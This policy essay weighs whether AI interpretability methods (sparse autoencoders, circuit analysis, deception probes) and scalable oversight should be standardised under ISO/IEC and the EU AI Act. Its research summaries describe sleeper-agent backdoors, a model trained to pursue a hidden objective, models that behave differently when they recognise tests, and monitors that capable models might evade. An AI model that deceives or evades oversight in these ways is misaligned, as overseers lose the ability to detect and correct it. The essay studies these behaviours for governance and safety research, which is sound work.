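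SC 42's main document on interpretability is the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025, ten months after its due date. It uses "explainability" as an umbrella term and doesn't distinguish it from interpretability. Unlike the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, its definition covers analysis by separate tools as well as explanations that the system itself produces.

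TS 6254 does draw another useful distinction, between a *rationale*, which identifies something that actually affected the decision, and a *justification*, which is information that would have been sufficient to reach it. The missing certificate is a justification and the graduation year is a rationale. Since an explanation can express either one, a provider could give the applicant a true and understandable explanation that omits the real cause. TS 6254 openly allows explanations for end users to favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings.

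The methods in TS 6254 include error analysis, *ablation* (removing part of a system to see what changes), explanations of single predictions or whole models, and models simple enough for people to read directly. The term *mechanistic interpretability*, which refers to the attempt to identify the computations inside a neural network, does not appear in its headings, definitions or abbreviations. But the list of methods is explicitly not exhaustive, and the document's definition of a "post hoc" explanation covers any analysis of a finished model, so a provider could use a mechanistic method under TS 6254. The document also has about two pages on evaluating the part of a system that provides explanations.

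JTC 21's drafts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them mentions mechanistic interpretability. In 2024 NIST listed interpretability and explainability techniques among the topics that needed more basic science before standardisation, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*.

### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so examining the numbers one by one isn't very informative. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that converts the list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope each entry, or *feature*, will correspond to one concept.

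1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations *h* at one layer.
2. The SAE's encoder converts *h* into a list of features *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. The rebuilt version is *ĥ*.
3. Training adjusts the SAE to make this quantity small:

   *loss* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* × (|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Researchers choose *λ* to balance the two. They then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example as "mentions of age". Finally, they switch the feature off or strengthen it, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

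A standard needs a defined target, and this method's target is poorly defined. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check the results against, and different sets of features can rebuild the activations about equally well. Feature labels can also mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that fails to activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. In the hiring tool, a feature labelled "mentions of age" might likewise fail to activate on "class of 1984", and an assessor who monitored only that feature would then miss the discrimination.

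Two teams can also get largely different features from almost identical training setups. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and text, varying only the random seed that sets the starting values. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, only 30% of features were shared across seeds. Agreement seems to fall as SAEs grow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched across seeds in an SAE with 512 features, but only 54.5% did in one with 32,768.

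Those percentages depend on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs two features if their similarity exceeds 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and also reports a stricter count that requires the encoder and decoder to agree. A standard would have to specify the matching rule before two laboratories could compare their results.

The disagreement between SAEs may matter less than it seems. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of them also seem to reflect the same underlying structure, which each SAE divides differently.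 A committee might therefore do better to require agreement on a conclusion, such as "the tool responds to age", than on a list of features.

SAEs don't have a general error rate either. Barez and colleagues report that 10% to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE almost never activate. In a test of a related method, researchers replaced parts of an 18-layer model with a sparse reconstruction, and the altered model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. An explanation of the reconstruction may therefore not apply to the original model.

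Researchers usually have to train and label a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each new model. Most of the evidence comes from two families of open models, Llama and Gemma, so a provider using another model would have little to cite.

### When analysts choose different settings

The closest thing to an interlaboratory study of mechanistic evidence is *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which examined *circuits*, the sets of connections inside a model that supposedly carry out a task. The task was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model was GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Analysts looking for a circuit must make several choices, including how to disable a connection and how to score the effect. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published work.

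Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file under the AI Act. Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) to the late layers.

Standardising the scoring method, the most influential choice, still left disagreement in 59.4% of pairs. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the figure fell to 27.1%. A committee could also easily standardise the wrong choice. How analysts disabled connections explained most of the variation in circuit size, but standardising it hardly reduced the disagreement between statements.

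Mahale proposes that a provider should be allowed to file a statement only if a large enough share of defensible analyses supports it. This rule is attractive for a standard because the committee doesn't have to decide which analysis settings are correct. In the study, the most common statement fell far short of even the loosest threshold, 80%.

The study covers one small model and one task, and it is a harder test of agreement than an ordinary interlaboratory study because its analyses don't follow one written method. If a standard fixed all seven choices, analysts would presumably agree more often. But the committee would still need evidence that its choices lead analysts to the real mechanism and not to the same wrong one.

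### Linear probes

A *linear probe* looks for one property that researchers have chosen in advance, such as deception.

1. Researchers collect examples with labels, such as 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 deceptive ones.
2. They run the model on each example and record the activations at one layer.
3. They fit a weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results to get a score.
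4. They choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.
5. They count its misses and false alarms on new examples.

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, subtracted its average activations for the answer "no" from those for "yes", and used the difference as the probe's weights. The probe scored an input with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time. The examples used to build the probe included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

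The researchers had planted that behaviour themselves, and they attributed the result to the large difference the trigger made to the activations. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might show a smaller difference.

Probes have a clearer target than SAEs because the labels define it. A probe can still detect something that merely correlates with the target, such as a nervous tone in the deceptive examples. Researchers can partly check for this by refitting the probe with random labels. If it scores 92% with the real labels and 90% with random ones, the first score is weak evidence of what the model represents.

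Two teams that use the same examples, layer and fitting rule should get nearly the same probe. If each team writes its own examples, the probes may be quite different, and an interlaboratory study could measure by how much. Teams have to fit a new probe for each model, but they can reuse the examples and the written procedure, so a committee could standardise those.

The error rates can be measured, but the 99% figure above isn't an error rate, because it comes from comparing pairs of inputs and doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose a probe catches 99% of deceptive conversations and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If 100 out of a million conversations are deceptive, the probe catches 99 of them but also flags about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct. A standard would have to limit false alarms separately from setting a detection rate, or reviewers would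 soon stop reading the flagged conversations.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. Researchers can test this by removing the probe's direction *w* from the activations:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) × *w*

If removing the information a probe detects changes the model's behaviour, the model probably relied on that information. If nothing changes, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection but advise against using them to judge a model's safety or alignment. A committee could still set maximum error rates for a probe used as an alarm, as it would for a pedestrian detector, without knowing how the model works.

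### Interpretability in pre-release audits

Developers already use these methods before they release models. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) among other methods. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. The experiment doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

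Later that year, Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and found internal features related to recognising tests. When the researchers suppressed some of them, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This kind of experiment can help show whether good test results depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. An outside laboratory would need access to the model's internals to repeat it, so a standard that required the experiment would also have to provide for that access.

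Other results have been disappointing. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAE features with ordinary linear probes for detecting harmful requests. The probes worked better on unfamiliar kinds of requests, and the team reduced its work on SAEs. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which tools for reading activations gave no clear benefit to AI agents that audit other models.

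An audit that finds nothing is especially easy to misread. If analysts have examined 30% of a model's computations and found no sign of deception, a mechanism for deception could still be in the other 70%. In practice, nobody knows how to calculate what percentage has been examined.

### Human feedback, written principles and scalable oversight

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. In *constitutional AI*, another AI makes many of the comparisons, using written principles.

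Both methods train a model towards a preference or a principle, which may differ from what is true or safe. People can prefer a confident wrong answer, for example. They also agree only moderately. In OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method has a general error rate, and the same written principles can produce different behaviour in another model. Since standards normally favour performance requirements, a committee has little reason to make either method compulsory. It could instead require developers to record who made the comparisons, how often they agreed and which principles were applied.

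*Scalable oversight* aims to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them, with help from other AI. In one version, *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

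That experiment had a clear target because the researchers knew the answers. In real use, nobody may know the answer to a question that exceeds human ability, so a committee would have to assume that results on answerable questions carry over. Success rates also vary so much between tasks that a committee could hardly assign a single rate to scalable oversight in general. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than its overseer on a chess-style rating scale. The rate was about 52% for debate and below 15% for the other three games they studied.

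### Four ways to include an unsettled method

| Form | What it could contain | What a provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | A survey of SAEs and probes, with known failures | Nothing |
| Informative annex | A worked example of a probe used as an alarm | Nothing |
| Duty to document | A list of facts to record about any internal analysis | Keep the record |
| Requirement on outcomes | A limit on undetected errors, with any method allowed | Meet the limit |

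A duty to document is the easiest way to create an obligation. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires organisations to document model training, evaluation and refinement, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the system's general logic, though not by means of circuits or features. A clause on interpretability might read:

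> **8.4 Analysis of internal workings.** The provider shall state whether it examined the model's internal workings to support a safety claim. If so, the provider shall record the model version, the components and inputs examined, the method, every setting tried, and the results from at least five random seeds. It shall also record whether altering the identified components changed the model's behaviour. If a search found nothing, the provider shall limit its conclusion to the components and inputs examined.

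An assessor can check this without deciding whether SAEs find real features. Without the first sentence, a provider could avoid the duty by never looking. The provider can still answer "no", but its customers and the authorities would then know that it had not looked.

The second kind of clause concerns the result. For the chest X-ray system, a committee could test whether radiologists notice the system's mistakes:

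> **9.3 Detection of errors by overseers.** Overseers shall detect at least 90% of the incorrect outputs in the test in Annex D and shall reject no more than 5% of the correct ones. The 95% confidence intervals shall lie within these limits. The provider may support overseers with any explanation, monitoring tool or AI assistant.

With 300 incorrect outputs in the test, the radiologists would have to catch about 280. A provider could use a probe, a debate between models or better training for its staff, and the clause wouldn't need revision when a better method appeared. But the test works only where its designers know the right answers, and it wouldn't reveal a blind spot shared by the radiologists and the AI assistant.

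### Enter now or wait?

Lan and colleagues think interpretability researchers have enough experience to start writing guidelines, as long as the guidelines stay minimal and open to revision. They point to biology, where a 2001 standard called MIAME listed the information researchers should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Developers already cite internal analyses in their safety work, and without guidelines, readers lack the information they need to judge those claims. The wait would also be longer than it seems, because an SC 42 project that began in early 2027 on the 36-month track would finish in early 2030.

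The case for waiting is that if the committee chose a poor method, providers would build tools around it, and many would presumably keep using it after researchers had found a better one. A certificate could also lead people to mistake a partial search for proof of safety. Barez and colleagues add a danger that ordinary products don't have: attackers could design inputs to evade a published monitor, and capable models might learn to represent information in ways the monitor can't read.

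These dangers apply mostly to compulsory methods and pass marks. Requiring developers to report settings, failed attempts and coverage carries much less risk, and the records would help researchers learn which methods deserve a stronger role in standards. Committees therefore have good reason to require documentation now and keep particular interpretability methods informative (non-binding).

### What would justify making a method normative

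The deciding result for a probe would come from a blind study across laboratories. The study could follow the chemists' rule, with eight laboratories applying one written method to five models whose misbehaviour the organisers know about. Each laboratory would fix its threshold in advance, then screen 3,300 independent conversations per model, 300 with misbehaviour and 3,000 without. By the 3/*n* rule, a laboratory that made no errors on a model could claim a miss rate below 1% and a false alarm rate below 0.1% for that model.

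The method would then have to work on models released after the committee had finalised it, and on some misbehaviour that nobody had planted. It should also catch cases that a reviewer reading the conversations would miss, since otherwise there is little reason for a standard to require access to the model's internals.

An SAE or circuit method could pass even if laboratories found different features, but at least 90% of them, say, should reach the same conclusion about what causes a behaviour, and altering the cause they identified should change the behaviour as they predicted. The organisers should include models in which they already know the cause, so that the laboratories can't pass merely by agreeing with one another.

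## Should frontier safety methods be standardised now or left to faster bodies?

People who work on AI governance have argued since at least 2019 about whether it makes more sense to take *frontier* methods, meaning those that deal with the most capable models, to formal standards bodies or to faster organisations. For example, if a deception probe passed its blind study in eight laboratories, its inventors could spend the next three years taking it through SC 42, or they could offer it to an organisation that publishes guidance within months.

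### The case for starting early

Peter Cihon argued for standards in *Supporting global coordination in AI development* (2019), a summary of a longer report published with the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Cihon worried that companies and governments racing to build advanced AI would spend too little on safety. If developers in rival countries follow the same published practices, they have some grounds to trust one another. Cihon also hoped standards would encourage companies to share what they learn about dangers and how to reduce them.

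The discussion under Cihon's summary offered little evidence that this works. A reader asked for past cases in which international standards had prevented a lot of harm at low cost, and the example given was energy efficiency, where national schemes such as the US Energy Star programme later spread abroad. But a fridge's electricity use is far easier to measure than a model's honesty.

In 2022 O’Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed Cihon's call on the Effective Altruism Forum. They had *transformative AI* in mind, which usually means AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Their argument rests on how safety measures often become law in the United States:

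1. Safety experts in industry converge on good practices through informal networks.
2. A private standards body turns some of those practices into a standard.
3. A law or regulation refers to the standard and so makes it compulsory.
4. International bodies such as ISO try to harmonise the result across countries.

A method that enters this sequence late may never make it into law. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that researchers can "tack on" standardisation after solving a safety problem. They also point out that standard-setting lets rival labs cooperate on safety with less legal risk. Competitors who agree among themselves to limit their products risk breaking antitrust law, but US law gives special protection to genuine standard-setting.

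They admit that industry employees fill many of the committee seats, that the process is slow, and that standardisation favours uniformity at a time when regulators might learn more from competing approaches.

### Fifty interviews about fairness

Roberts and Ziosi reach a different conclusion. They asked 50 interviewees about a test case, harmful bias in large language models, which they chose because fairness was a relatively mature subject until language models complicated it. They interviewed people who write standards at the formal bodies, people at competing organisations such as industry consortia, and people in companies and governments who would use the standards, because committee members alone might have been too loyal to their own institutions. One interviewee said that to some committee members, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

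The interviewees generally thought international standards could help, but described several obstacles besides the cost of taking part. Few companies adopt international AI standards, partly because consortia and government institutes publish so many similar documents that users feel overwhelmed.

Differences in values between countries are another obstacle. Under the US four-fifths rule, a selection process looks suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. If an employer interviews 50% of the men who apply and 41% of the women, the ratio is 82% and the process passes. According to one interviewee, using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. An international committee can hardly agree on a number if one country's threshold is illegal in another, so it will probably specify a procedure instead.

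Language models also make the technical problem harder. Researchers know several ways to reduce bias in a system that accepts or rejects applicants. Experts agree much less about what a fair result would be for a language model, because it writes text, serves many purposes and changes often. A committee that works by consensus therefore has little it can put in a standard.

Roberts and Ziosi consider three responses to the slowness of formal standards bodies, including replacing them with newer organisations and making more use of their fast-track procedures. The Internet Engineering Task Force largely replaced the formal bodies for internet standards, but companies needed those standards for their products to work together, whereas an AI model still works if its developer ignores a safety standard. Fast-track procedures involve less scrutiny and are still slow compared with AI development.

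One proposal is to divide the work. Formal bodies would handle "trailing-edge" issues, which are well established and suit process and management standards. Consortia and safety institutes would handle "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test the newest models, and supply the technical detail that the formal standards leave out.

The study has limits, some of which Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge. They did not design the case study to be representative, and fairness depends unusually heavily on values and national law. Countries probably disagree less about whether a model should help someone build a weapon than about fairness, although the tests for weapons-related help change faster. The paper attributes views to "many" or "multiple" interviewees without giving numbers. It also doesn't compare methods that went through a formal body with methods that didn't, so it can't show which route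 reduced more harm.

Roberts and Ziosi also don't give a rule for deciding when an issue has moved from the leading edge to the trailing edge. In a comment on O'Keefe and colleagues' post, Cihon suggested a method that might serve, a regular survey asking experts how mature each safety practice is and which ones to standardise first. In the same comment, Cihon accepted that standards have difficulty influencing "the vanguard" and mostly spread its practices to everyone else, which is close to Roberts and Ziosi's view. Both sides would standardise settled practice, and they differ mainly on how much researchers should invest in the formal bodies before their own methods are settled.

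### The faster instruments

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models that pose a *systemic risk* must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and keep the models secure, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, less than a year after the Act came into force and three weeks before the duties began to apply.

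Companies that follow the voluntary code don't get a presumption of conformity, but the Commission promises them a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The code's drafters were independent, but industry still tried to influence it. The code missed its original date of 2 May amid an intense lobbying campaign by the largest technology companies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’*.

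Finishing the code quickly also left questions open. Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to describe the arrangement in its own safety framework. More than 15 months after the code was finished, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still working out how to interpret this commitment, and offered providers a checklist. A formal committee might have settled some of these questions before publication, but it would probably not have finished drafting yet.

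Industry and government can also publish guidance faster than formal standards bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical reports. Each developer can also write its own framework, stating which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do if they appear. Government safety institutes issue guidance, such as NIST's AI 800 series.

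| Instrument | Speed | Openness | Independence from developers | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 standard | Usually 18 to 36 months | Confidential drafts; most texts cost money | Moderate: countries vote, but companies supply many experts | None by itself |
| Harmonised standard | 41 months for EN 18286 | Confidential drafts, then a public enquiry | Moderate, with a Commission check | Presumption of conformity |
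| EU code of practice | Under a year from the Act's entry into force | Wide consultation; free to read | Independent drafters, but heavy lobbying | Helps to show compliance |
| Safety institute guidance | Months for a draft, but AI 800-1 was still a draft after two years | Often open to comment; free to read | Fairly high, though governments can change an institute's priorities | None by itself |
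| Frontier Model Forum report | Can take only months | Free to read, but members control the content | Low | None by itself |
| Developer's own framework | As fast as the developer wants | The developer largely decides what to publish | None | Signatories of the EU code need one |

Roberts and Ziosi want formal bodies to work with these faster organisations. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI already have liaisons with ISO and IEC's AI committees, but links with the safety institutes appeared weak. The Commission's October 2026 reform proposal could help because it would allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions, according to The Brussels Times. A method from an institute or consortium might then gain legal weight without JTC 21 rewriting it. The conditions are important because a method from the developers' own forum might gain legal weight in the same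 way.

Formal bodies could also contribute decades of experience with rules on testers' competence and impartiality, which the faster bodies lack. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. ISO/IEC 17025 sets similar requirements for testing laboratories, and a committee could adapt them to AI evaluators without deciding which evaluation is best.

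### Does the standard bind a frontier developer at all?

A safety method could take four years to reach a harmonised standard and still not apply to the companies its inventors had in mind. As of October 2026, the Commission had requested AI Act standards only for high-risk systems, not for the separate duties of general-purpose model providers.

The Commission wants to test the code of practice before it requests standards for those duties. This could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

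The 2030 date looks realistic. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work went as fast as it did for EN 18286, the first citation would come in June 2030. At the average pace for harmonised standards, it would come in early 2033.

Until then, the Act lets providers rely on the code. A company that declines to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet the Act's duties. According to King & Spalding, the AI Office already enforces those duties for new models and can enforce them for older ones from August 2027. A researcher who wants to influence what frontier developers do in Europe next year therefore has more to gain from approaching the AI Office than from joining JTC 21.

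SC 42's standards don't bind anyone by themselves, but some frontier developers use them. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 as an example. In other industries, a dominant buyer can force its suppliers to get certified, but language models have customers in so many sectors that few buyers have that much power over a developer.

ETUC reported in February 2026 that SC 42 had approved ISO/IEC 26200, a framework for evaluating large language models and using them responsibly. It will cover testing, bias and risk management in fields such as healthcare and finance. This comes close to frontier safety, but the published description doesn't mention dangerous capabilities.

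SC 42 plans amendments on AI agents, and other standards groups are also working on the subject. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, told SC 42 about a new project on trust frameworks for agents (*LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI*, 2025). In July 2026, ITU also launched a focus group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, 2026). A month later, ISO's blockchain committee was voting on a proposal on "agent trustworthiness", according to ISO's list of new projects (2026).

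Roberts and Ziosi warn that overlapping texts allow "forum shopping". For example, a developer that already gives each of its agents an identity number might adopt a standard on identification and ignore a stricter one on human oversight.

### Three objections to the whole route

Some critics would keep safety researchers away from standards altogether because they think consensus produces weak requirements. SC 42 has 45 participating countries, and a text that all of them can accept may require little of the most careful developers. Cihon answers that standards exist to raise the minimum level of safety. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a public minimum gives outsiders something to judge developers against, even without a law. This is a good reply if much of the danger comes from companies that lag behind on safety, but it is weaker if the worst risks appear first in one or two leading models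 whose developers already exceed the standard.

Certificates may also reassure people without reducing risk. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees noted that a language model's certificate could lose its value soon after it is issued because the model keeps changing. They thought it might be better to certify the organisation, but a buyer would learn even less about the model from that.

O'Keefe and colleagues would build safeguards into the standards body itself. Their ideal body would state how much each standard reduces worst-case risk, and would forbid companies from inferring that a system is safe merely because they had completed a checklist. A committee could add that prohibition to a draft in one sentence, but nobody has reliable numbers for how much most safety methods reduce worst-case risk.

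Standards work also takes time from research. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that safety researchers should not reallocate their time "lightly". Cihon suggests that AI labs employ staff to follow the committees, as other large companies do. These staff could bring in a researcher for a single meeting or collect comments on a draft. Cihon adds that individuals can do this for the wider safety community, as Tony Barrett has done with NIST. If someone pays the staff, and the researcher gives up one week instead of half of every week for two years, most of the objection no longer applies.

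### Comparing two projects

A funder can compare projects with a rough formula:

*expected risk reduction per euro* = (*r* × *a* × *c* × *R*) / *cost*

Here *r* is the chance that the result is ready in time, *a* the chance that the committee then adopts the text, and *c* the chance that the adopted text changes a developer's conduct. *R* is the amount of risk this change removes, in any unit used for both projects. If someone else would probably have proposed the same clause, the funder should lower *a*.

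In this example, one project drafts and defends a clause on test statistics that would require developers to report an upper confidence bound on failure rates and stop counting variants of one scenario as independent trials. The other project runs the blind study of a deception probe and then tries to make the probe a compulsory alarm. All the numbers are invented.

| | Test statistics | Interpretability |
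|---|---|---|
| Ready in time (*r*) | 90% | 30% |
| Committee adopts it (*a*) | 50% | 20% |
| Developer's conduct changes (*c*) | 20% | 50% |
| Risk removed (*R*) | 2 points | 20 points |
| Cost | €200,000 | €1 million |
| Expected reduction | 0.18 points | 0.6 points |
| Expected reduction per €1 million | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |

The statistics already exist, so that project is likely to be ready. But a developer can report a poor bound and release the model anyway, which is easier than ignoring a compulsory alarm, so *c* is only 20%.

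The statistics project is better value for money, but not by much. Because the factors multiply, raising any one of the interpretability project's first four figures by half would make the two equal. The ranking therefore depends on the probe's chance of being ready, which could be wrong by far more than that. It might be 15% or 60%, which would put the interpretability project at 0.3 or 1.2 points per €1 million.

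Estimates of *R* could vary much more widely. Someone who considers hidden deception the main danger from advanced AI might give a working alarm 200 points, while someone who expects ordinary tests to catch the same behaviour might give it 2. The result ranges from 6 points per €1 million down to 0.06, so the ranking depends on *R*. The two projects rank equally at 30 points, when a working alarm removes 15 times as much risk as better statistics.

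False reassurance could also lower *R*. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the probe misses the deception that matters and developers relax their other precautions, adding 30 points of risk. The average value of *R* then falls from 20 points to 10 (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30), and the interpretability project's result halves to 0.3.

Whether a standard binds frontier developers doesn't necessarily affect how research projects rank against each other. If two projects go to the same committee and its standard turns out to be half as influential as expected, the value of each project halves and their ranking stays the same. Whether the standard is binding matters more when a researcher decides where to send a finished result.

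For example, once the statistics clause exists, its author could spend 40 hours, worth €2,500, proposing it for CAISI's draft guidance on uplift. The guidance is voluntary, so an accepted clause might have only a 5% chance of changing a developer's conduct. If the chance that CAISI accepts it is 30%, the expected reduction is 0.03 points, which is a sixth of the committee project's expected reduction at an eightieth of the cost.
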